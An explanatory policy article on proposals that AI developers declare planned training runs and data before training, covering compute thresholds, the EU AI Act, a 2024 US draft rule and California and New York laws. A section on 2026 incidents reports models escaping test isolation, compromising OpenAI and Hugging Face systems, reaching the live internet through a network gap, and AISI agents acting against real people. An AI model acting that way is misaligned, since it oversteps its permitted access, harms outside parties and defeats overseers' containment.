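# Registries of intent: requiring AI developers to declare systems and data plans before training

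## What is a registry of intent for AI training?

A registry of intent is an official record of AI systems that developers plan to train. Each entry is a declaration that a developer files with a public authority before training begins. It describes one planned system and the data the developer intends to use.

"Registry of intent" is a descriptive phrase with no settled meaning in law. The nearest term in the European Union's AI Act is "notification". Belfield (2025) uses "prenotify" for the same step in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but prefers "information sharing before training" in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote of "registration and reporting requirements" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The loose vocabulary causes confusion because "registration" can refer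 to a planned model, a finished model or a company.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company decides to build a new general-purpose model, one that can write, program and answer questions instead of doing a single job. In the planning stage, staff decide roughly how large the model will be, reserve the computer chips and find the money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

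Next, engineers and contract workers collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and some harmful material, then put the rest into a format that a model can learn from. Developers decide how to handle copyrighted work, private information and dangerous technical knowledge at this stage, because this is when engineers can most easily leave such material out.

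A training run is a continuous computing job in which a model learns from data. The software runs the model on examples, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce them slightly. Developers often test ideas in small runs before pre-training, the first large run, which gives the model its general abilities. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but needs more work before it makes a good product.

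That work happens in post-training. Engineers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Good answers may be ones that people prefer or ones that a program can verify, as in mathematics. The engineers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. The company can now use the system internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about this period. The company may later release the system to the public and then update it, usually building on the same base model because repeating pre-training would cost too much.

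A declaration would fall near the start of this sequence, after the company has reserved its chips and before it begins the large pre-training run. The AI Act refers to the same period when it says that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore conclude that developers should estimate their computing needs before that run starts. By the time pre-training is about to begin, however, the company has already gathered much of the data it will use, so a declaration of the data it intends to obtain would have to come earlier, or in two parts.

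The boundary between one project and the next is also unclear, because the stages overlap and a single base model can have many descendants. The European Commission treats everything that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, with a lifecycle that begins when the run starts. A registry could borrow that rule and ask for one declaration per large pre-training run. The rule is simple, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a plan filed before pre-training now covers less of what will determine the finished system's abilities.

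### Why regulators count computing operations

A duty to declare needs a test for which projects are large enough to matter, and the test has to work before the model exists. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. People easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

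A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10^25 FLOP, about what 53,000 of those chips can perform in a week at top speed. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher.

Belfield grants that regulating by what a model can do would be more direct than counting training operations, but people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. This is partly because it is hard to predict when abilities will appear. Anderljung and colleagues observe that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, while particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. By contrast,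 a developer can estimate training compute beforehand from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the job will use them and how long it will run.

Heim and Koessler see other advantages in compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. A firm that rents out chips can confirm the amount of compute without learning the developer's technical secrets. A high threshold also exempts small companies that can't afford enough compute to reach it.

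Training compute is still a rough guide to what a model can do. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained only to play chess might use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and be able to do nothing else. Some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Post-training can also improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cited in 2024, although fine-tuning at the time usually used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

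Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that critics should judge thresholds by their purpose. In their view, compute should identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a similar view, but criticizes existing regimes for attaching duties to training compute and none to inference, the computing a finished model does when people use it. That gap is serious for a full system of AI regulation but matters less for a registry of intent, which needs only a way to decide who has to file.

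### Notice, waiting period and approval

How much a registry of intent would constrain a developer depends on what happens after the developer files. If the registry requires only advance notice, the developer informs the authority and continues working. The AI Act contains a duty of this kind. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, but it can keep working while officials read the notice.

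A waiting period adds a fixed delay. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and then generally wait 30 days before completing the deal. The merger can go ahead if the authorities do nothing, but the delay gives them time to read the filing, ask questions and, if they see a reason, go to court.

Under prior approval, a project may start only once the authority has agreed. In the United States, for instance, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before testing it. Anderljung and colleagues use this example to show that governments sometimes control research and development as well as sales. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a similar design for AI. Before training, an agency would decide whether the project is significant enough to need oversight by a certification board, and the developer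 would have to submit a full specification of the model's architecture and training data.

A basic registry of intent requires only notice, but the requirements could grow. Belfield sketches a path on which companies first give notice before training, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need permission, as they do for rocket launches. Someone who opposes licensing could reasonably resist registration for that reason. But supporting registration does not commit anyone to the later steps. Anderljung and colleagues think licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that applying it to the systems of 2023 could create excessive burdens.

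### Registers of finished models and of companies

A release-time registry lists models shortly before developers offer them to users. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes a central government database to which developers would report qualifying models before public deployment. Because people can test the model by then, its entry can include measured abilities, whereas a declaration of intent could include only forecasts. But the authority learns about the model later, when the company may already have been using it internally.

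A register of companies identifies who is in the business. New York will soon have something close to one under its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers, roughly the biggest companies training the most capable models, will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. They must do so before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

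This resembles a registry of intent in its timing but not in its contents. The statutory text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to list, among other things, the names under which it does business, the addresses of its offices and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns five percent or more of it. These items identify the company and its owners, but an official could not learn from them what the company plans to train next.

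Many developers also use the term "model registry" for a private database of the models they have trained, which they keep to track versions and compare runs. A regulatory review also titled *AI Model Registries* warns readers not to confuse the two kinds of registry.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea took shape in July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, in two publications that share an author, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about their models, and that the public could not know who was building more powerful ones. They proposed that governments set up national registries for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would have to describe, in confidence, each model's size,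 training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and the data files themselves. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so removal would bar the model from use.

This proposal is more a precursor of the registry of intent than an example of one. Its purpose was to tell governments who was training the most advanced models, but a developer can report "known capabilities" only once it has a model to examine, and the ban applies to using a model, not training it. As published, the proposal would let a company train first and register just before launch. Registration would not necessarily bring further obligations, though Hadfield and colleagues described it as a foundation for licensing if lawmakers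 later wanted it. Filings would be confidential, unlike those in the public database that the EU's draft AI Act then included.

Anderljung and 23 co-authors proposed registration as a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, alongside safety standards and ways to enforce them. The group came from universities, research institutes, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement by an employer. They left the form of registration open, suggesting that governments might begin with voluntary disclosure, make some of it compulsory, and add audits and protection for whistleblowers. Their closest proposal to a pre-training duty was that a licence to develop frontier models could require a company to assess the risks before each new training run.

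Belfield later filled in much of the missing detail by listing eight kinds of information that a company could share before a training run, including the expected dates, the expected compute and a description of the pre-training data. American state lawmakers have so far focused on other measures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the laws of California, New York and Illinois under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

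## Why declare a system before training it instead of at release?

If developers file before training, officials learn about a model months earlier than they would from a release-time registry, but they get estimates instead of test results. Whether the earlier notice is worth that loss depends on what officials could do with the extra months.

Belfield says early filing warns governments and testers, helps them assess risks better, and lets them later hold a company to what it said it would do. Another argument is that a model can cause harm before it is released, as happened in 2026.

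### Warning and time to prepare

Until recently, Belfield writes, governments learned of a powerful new model from the blog post that announced it. Officials who find out that late have to rush their response, and they may impose restrictions out of proportion to the danger. If governments knew before training began, outside testers could keep staff free for the weeks when the model was due to be ready. Cyber agencies could prepare their defences, and schools and retraining services could plan ahead.

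Advance notice would most clearly help testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill. Federal review of new models in the United States is also voluntary. When officials briefed selected companies on a framework for it in August 2026, the companies still did not know how to approach the government or how long a review would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An agency with a calendar of coming models could at least estimate how long companies would have to wait.

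Advance notice does not guarantee testers access to a model, though. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. That warning would apply equally to a model that AISI had known about for a year. Testers could also plan their work with shorter notice, such as a duty to notify them three months before release. Notice before training adds most where preparation is slow, such as hiring specialists, building tests for a new kind of danger, or repairing weak software in hospitals and power companies.

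The argument is weaker for schools and job centres. They need to know what a model will be able to do, and they can learn little about that from a finishing date. Training can also be delayed. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards a model for good answers or actions) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would have had to correct any finishing date it had declared for that run.

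### Better risk assessment

Belfield's second benefit is that officials could check the parts of a declaration against each other. A company could declare the length of the training run, the compute it expects to use, the size of the dataset and the abilities it expects the system to have. AI systems improve smoothly with more compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, so these four things should be consistent. If they aren't, officials have a reason to ask questions.

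An official can check part of a declaration with simple multiplication. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and plans to run them for 90 days at 40% of that speed. Together they would perform about 9.7 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). If the same declaration puts training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four-fifths of the capacity has no stated purpose. There may be an innocent explanation, such as smaller experiments on the same chips, but the official knows to ask about the difference.

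The description of the data can also help a regulator prepare. If a developer plans to train on biological sequences, for example, the regulator can arrange early for experts to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Belfield adds that security agencies could use the notice to protect the dataset and the computers from spying and sabotage during training.

Forecasts of ability are the weak part, and Belfield concedes that nobody can make them perfectly. Judging ability is hard even when the model already exists, as OpenAI's Astra shows. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have a "critical" level of hacking ability, the level at which its policy demands the strictest safeguards. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gathered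 more evidence and ran more tests before confirming the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It needed more than three weeks of extra work to be confident about a model it already had, so a forecast made before training deserves much less trust.

The forecast could still be worth collecting, because after several runs an authority could compare each company's predictions with its test results and learn which companies predict reliably. But for any single model, the early filing is useful mainly for checking the inputs and choosing the right tests.

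### Accountability

A declaration would record which teams will test the model, what support they will have and how many weeks they will get. After training, the authority could ask whether the teams got that support and time. Belfield also expects companies to feel some pressure from comparison, since one company's precise and accurate plans make a rival's vague ones look worse.

Nobody has tested this with declarations, but large developers already make a looser kind of promise in their published safety policies, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous in specified ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. They could make that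 case because OpenAI had published them. Earlier in the year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

Critics can evidently hold a company to its written commitments, but the two sides can still argue at length about whether a model has reached a given level. A declaration about one training run could be more concrete. If the developer promises in it that an outside laboratory will have six weeks with the model, the laboratory can later confirm whether that happened.

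Companies held to their filed plans would respond by promising less. A developer can file a plan so loose that it is hard to break. The pressure from comparison works only if somebody reads the plans side by side, and in a confidential registry only the authority can do that. Heavy penalties for changing course would be even worse, because they could discourage a company from pausing a dangerous training run. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, were departures from its plans. The accountability argument is a poor basis for punishing wrong forecasts, but it holds up well for things a company controls, such as who tests a model and for how long, provided the company can revise its plan and explain why.

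### Harm before release

These three benefits concern what officials would know. The fourth argument is that damage may already have happened by the time a developer files at release.

A model can be stolen before it is released, because its parameters, also called weights, are computer files that a thief can copy as soon as they exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that securing very powerful systems may be more than private companies can manage, and cites a report by the research organisation RAND on the difficulty of keeping weights from determined states. An early declaration would let a security agency offer help before there is anything to steal. But it would also add the system to a list of valuable targets that spies would want to read. Belfield replies that the largest computing sites are increasingly hard to hide, since their power supply is often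 visible in satellite images, and would share sensitive security details only with governments. This reply addresses the risk of revealing where the chips are better than the risk of the registry being breached.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies also typically use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A register that listed models only as they approached release would not have included it for most of that time. A declaration before training would have told officials that a large model was coming, but they would have needed a later report to learn how well it could hack. Regular reports on internal use could provide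 that information without any filing before training.

The most alarming possibility is that developers lose control of a model while they are still building or testing it. In October 2026 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), described "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". That is good support for the premise that release is too late to start paying attention, but it doesn't endorse compulsory filing. AISI said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements and wanted to develop good practice with the companies. The Commons committee was more demanding, and counted insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

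### Would a declaration have prevented the incidents of 2026?

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that staff could see the full extent of the danger. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

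A declaration filed before training would probably have included hacking tests and a commitment to run them in isolation. That alone would have changed nothing, though a good examiner might have achieved more by asking what the company was monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. Someone reading a detailed plan could have found that gap. It is much less certain that an official would have asked about monitoring, or that the answer would have led the company to fix the weakness that the models exploited.

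Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, but without breaking out. Staff had accidentally given them internet access that this phase was meant to exclude, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The plan was sound but staff did not follow it, so filing it with a government would not have helped.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own during a hacking test, when agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) went beyond their instructions and took sustained action against real people. The testers had deliberately given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest hacking tests and was able to resume most of its evaluation work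 by the start of October. A registry of training plans would have missed this case because it happened during a test, which a public body was running.

The case closest to what a registry would cover began on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access while doing a search task as part of its training. It was meant to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run. Days later it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, to confirm that the gap was fixed and test its defences with further attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government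 Sites*, and the company expects to need more.

OpenAI already had a safety case for this work, the kind of structured safety argument that Belfield would add to a registry only later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's statement: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The assumption was false, and a government official could not have discovered that by reading the safety case. Someone had to test the network restrictions, and the model found a hole in them before anyone else did.

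A registry might have helped the next day. If officials had held a current list of large runs, with a contact for each, they could have warned other developers who relied on similar restrictions. That would have required OpenAI to report the incident promptly, and the Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another of Britain's gaps.

A declaration made before pre-training could also have been many months old by the time of the July and September incidents. These took place in testing and in training where the model acted as an agent, both of which usually come well after pre-training starts. While the September pause was still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A duty at that point would apply much closer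 to the time when the danger arises. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

The incidents strongly support controls during development but give much weaker support for declarations. Declaring a system before training would help an authority identify which training runs those controls should apply to and when to inspect them, but it could not replace the inspections.

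### The case for waiting

McKernon and colleagues chose to require registration before deployment rather than before training. They want a registry to ask for as little as possible, and mainly for information that already exists about a model. The main argument for this timing is that it makes less work for companies and officials. Companies train many models they never release, and if they had to register before training, they would have to write up those models too, and officials would have to read the filings.

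Waiting until release to require registration also makes enforcement easier. Under one proposal, businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify that its developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. This check can't work before release, because the model has no outside customers yet.

The burden on developers looks small for the largest runs. Belfield argues that companies already hold the information, since nobody starts such an expensive job without deciding when, where and how to do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents that company safety policies commonly specify when staff will test a model, including during training, and under what conditions the company will stop developing it. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and a written plan takes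 few resources by comparison. This argument is weaker for a smaller developer with no such policies, and it doesn't address the work of officials who have to read the filings. A high compute threshold would reduce both problems by keeping the number of declarations down.

A company may use a model heavily without ever selling it, or decide against releasing it because it is dangerous. A registry tied to release would leave out such models, even though these are cases where a government would most want to know that the model exists.

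A more serious objection is that officials might act on predicted abilities that never appear. Belfield hopes that early warning will prevent panicky clampdowns, but a forecast of a dangerous model could just as easily provoke one. A reassuring forecast could also do harm by making testers less careful. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability, which would tie duties to what a model can do instead of what its developer predicted. A registry of intent can coexist with such rules if officials use declarations only to decide which models to test, but the objection holds if they use them to decide which models are safe.

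Early filing also reveals a developer's plans. Belfield accepts that competitors could infer a model's release date, performance and cost from a public declaration, and that companies fear rivals would change their own plans to beat them. So publication could speed up the race that many supporters of registration want to slow. Confidential filing would remove most of that danger if the authority could keep the filings secret, but schools and the wider public would not get the warning that Belfield wants them to have.

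Declaring a system before training does not reduce any risk by itself. McKernon and colleagues describe registration in other industries as a first step that makes later action possible. For example, a company on a corporate register has to name someone who can receive legal papers, which doesn't prevent fraud but lets a court know whom to summon. A register of AI companies or finished models could serve the same purpose. Early filing adds knowledge of particular models while they are still in development, and its value depends on whether anyone has the staff and legal power to follow up.

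The early declaration should be short. The developer could state the dates, the compute, the broad kinds of data and the testing plans, which it largely controls, and report the system's abilities later, once it has measured them. McKernon and colleagues already propose that developers confirm or update their entries twice a year, so collecting the information in stages would not be a large departure from their design.

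## Which laws and bills have asked for notice before training?

A notification duty in the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a registry of intent now in force. In September 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would have covered plans further into the future and led to more questions, but it never took effect. American states have since passed laws on advanced AI, and California legislators introduced tougher bills in December 2026. These state measures mostly concern the models companies already have or how fast they develop new ones, and a company can usually comply without announcing an upcoming training run.

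### What developers must tell the European Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once its general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known" that the model will have them. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed several duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change this article.

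The words "it becomes known" make this a duty to give advance notice, but they do not clearly require anyone to file before training starts. According to a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, developers can know whether they will pass the threshold "before the training is completed", which is a looser standard. The European Commission's guidelines are stricter, counting the two weeks from the estimate that a developer should make before pre-training. Even then, a developer that finished its estimate the day before the run could file almost two weeks into training.

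The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A developer could therefore dispute the date on which it "knew" that a training run would cross the threshold. That would be hard if the run was planned at ten times the threshold, but much easier if it was planned just below the threshold and later grew.

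Because training runs can grow, the Commission says a developer whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. Compute is counted cumulatively, so a company may first have to notify the Commission when it plans a large round of post-training, months after pre-training has finished.

The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP), and a description of how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. An official learns from such a notice that a company is building something large. The guidelines do not require the company to say when the run will start, what data it will use or who will test the result, all of which Belfield would include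 in a declaration.

Developers have to say much more if they want to escape the stricter duties. Along with its notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception because it presents no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission then expects the developer to describe the model's actual or likely abilities, including forecast benchmark scores. It also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples, and how staff selected and processed the data. A full declaration of intent would contain roughly the same information. Oddly, the Commission therefore gets the fullest early account of models whose developers say they present no systemic risk, and perhaps only a number and a method for the rest.

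A developer's duties still apply while officials consider such an argument. The developer also cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that someone has to manage. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first show the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. This is the closest the European system comes to requiring an updated declaration after a material change, and it applies only to developers that have won an exemption.

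Failing to notify the Commission does not delay the stricter duties, which apply from the moment a model meets the condition. If the Commission discovers a model that a developer should have reported, it can classify the model itself and fine the developer. Releasing a model as open source does not remove the duty to notify.

A company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute must also notify the Commission, which will normally treat it as the provider of a new model. For a model originally trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it thought few modifications were that large but expected the number to rise.

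### Models that never reach the European market

The duty applies to the "provider" of a model, and a developer becomes a provider only by placing the model on the EU market. It doesn't matter where the company is based or whether it charges for the model. But a company that trains a very large model and keeps it entirely out of Europe does not have to notify anyone.

*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes two exclusions for models that have not yet reached the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping, and Article 2(8) places them outside the law's scope. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with requiring notice before training, because every model is in development before it reaches the market.

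The European Commission appears to resolve the conflict by looking at what the developer intends. Its FAQ tells providers to notify the Commission about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a company has to file while the model is still in development only if it plans a European release. This leaves a gap, because companies often decide where to release a model only after they have seen what it can do, and a company that was genuinely undecided could say that the duty did not yet apply.

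The Commission narrows the gap by reading "placing on the market" broadly. Under its guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally counts if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers could open an account would probably be covered. It is much less clear that the duty would cover a laboratory that used an unreleased model only to help its researchers design the next one, though such use is one of the main reasons for wanting notice before release.

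A developer can also supply a model to another company on the clear condition that nobody uses it in the EU. If the customer builds it into a European product anyway, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties. By then the training is over, and the Commission is dealing with a company that did not train the model.

A registry of intent could avoid these problems by applying to the training run, wherever the developer planned to sell the model. But a European registry of that kind would need a different legal basis for jurisdiction, such as the location of the computers or the company, and would miss a run outside Europe by a company with no European office. The market test covers many foreign developers because they want European customers.

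### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission emphasised cooperation. Models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Early notice is now more useful because it gives officials time to evaluate a model before release.

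The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for these rules, began enforcing them by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler says the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and asked more questions of those whose models did. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal a model that nobody had notified it about.

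Outsiders cannot easily judge whether developers give notice early. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, which are subject to the stricter duties. The list is subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not have to show whether a developer gave notice before training or just before launch, and it can include models that the Commission classified on its own initiative.

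### The rule the United States proposed in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful AI models. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*.

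The draft would have required a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The bureau would have heard about fewer models than the Commission does, but earlier. A run planned well ahead would normally have appeared in at least one notice, and often two, before it began.

The rule would also have required a company to report a computing cluster, meaning a group of machines joined by a very fast network, if its theoretical top speed for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second. That is about 320,000 of the Nvidia A100 chips that Heim and Koessler use as an example. At top speed, a cluster of that size would reach the rule's threshold for reporting a training run, 10^26 operations, in under 12 days, though real training jobs run well below top speed. A company that reported such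 a cluster but no training run could therefore have expected to be asked what the machines were for.

After receiving the quarterly notice, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered its training activities, the measures protecting them from theft and sabotage, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A planned run has no test results yet, so the company could have described only its preparations for some of these topics.

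After a company had reported once, it would have had to file for the next seven quarters, even if it had no activity to report. The bureau would have had almost two years of signed statements, and it could have drawn conclusions from a missing report, because a company that had dropped its plans would still have had to say so. A company that carried on secretly would have had to make a false statement, which is more serious than failing to file a form.

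The American design was closer to a registry of intent than the European duty is. It explicitly required companies to report their plans, applied regardless of whether or where they would sell the model, and gave officials a routine way to follow up. But it was not a licensing scheme, and a company could have started its training run before the bureau had finished writing its questions. The reports were for the government, so the design would not have produced a public register.

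President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. This did not automatically withdraw the draft rule, but it removed the instruction the bureau was carrying out. The bureau never issued a final version, so developers never had to file these quarterly notices. The bureau had some practice at asking the questions from a pilot survey of the industry earlier in 2024, but nobody knows how well the full system would have worked.

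### From SB 1047 to the state laws in force

While the federal rule was being developed, California considered the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models of roughly the same size as those covered by the federal draft. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Under the April 2024 version, the developer would also have had to send a copy of the protocol to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

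California's SB 1047 originally demanded preparation more than notice. The state would have received a document explaining how the developer meant to keep the model safe, and would have learned from its arrival that a large run was coming. Legislators removed the proposed state office before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Among other objections, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to any registry with a high compute threshold, and supporters have to answer it by claiming only that the registry would reveal the largest projects.

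Wiener's next bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the duties before training. According to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, large frontier developers must instead publish a framework for managing serious risks, assess those risks, and publish transparency reports. The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments. The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a new model.

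The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer to include a company that has only "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The law thus begins to apply at about the time a registry of intent would require a declaration, but the company does not have to tell the state that training has begun. An amendment to add such a notice could use the existing definition and agency, and would need to settle only the deadline and the contents.

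Under New York's RAISE Act, a new developer's first disclosure statement could reach officials before its first large training run. The statement does not list the company's projects, so officials get no similar warning about its later models. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws has no heading for notice of planned training, though such notice could perhaps count as a new kind of transparency.

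### California's bills of December 2026

The incidents of 2026 led California legislators to return to the subject. On 7 December they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). AB 1 and SB 27 have drawn the most attention. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that both are still proposals and that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

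AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the same as Europe's, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill. The sponsor's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), objects that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, had to be reported under SB 53. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it.

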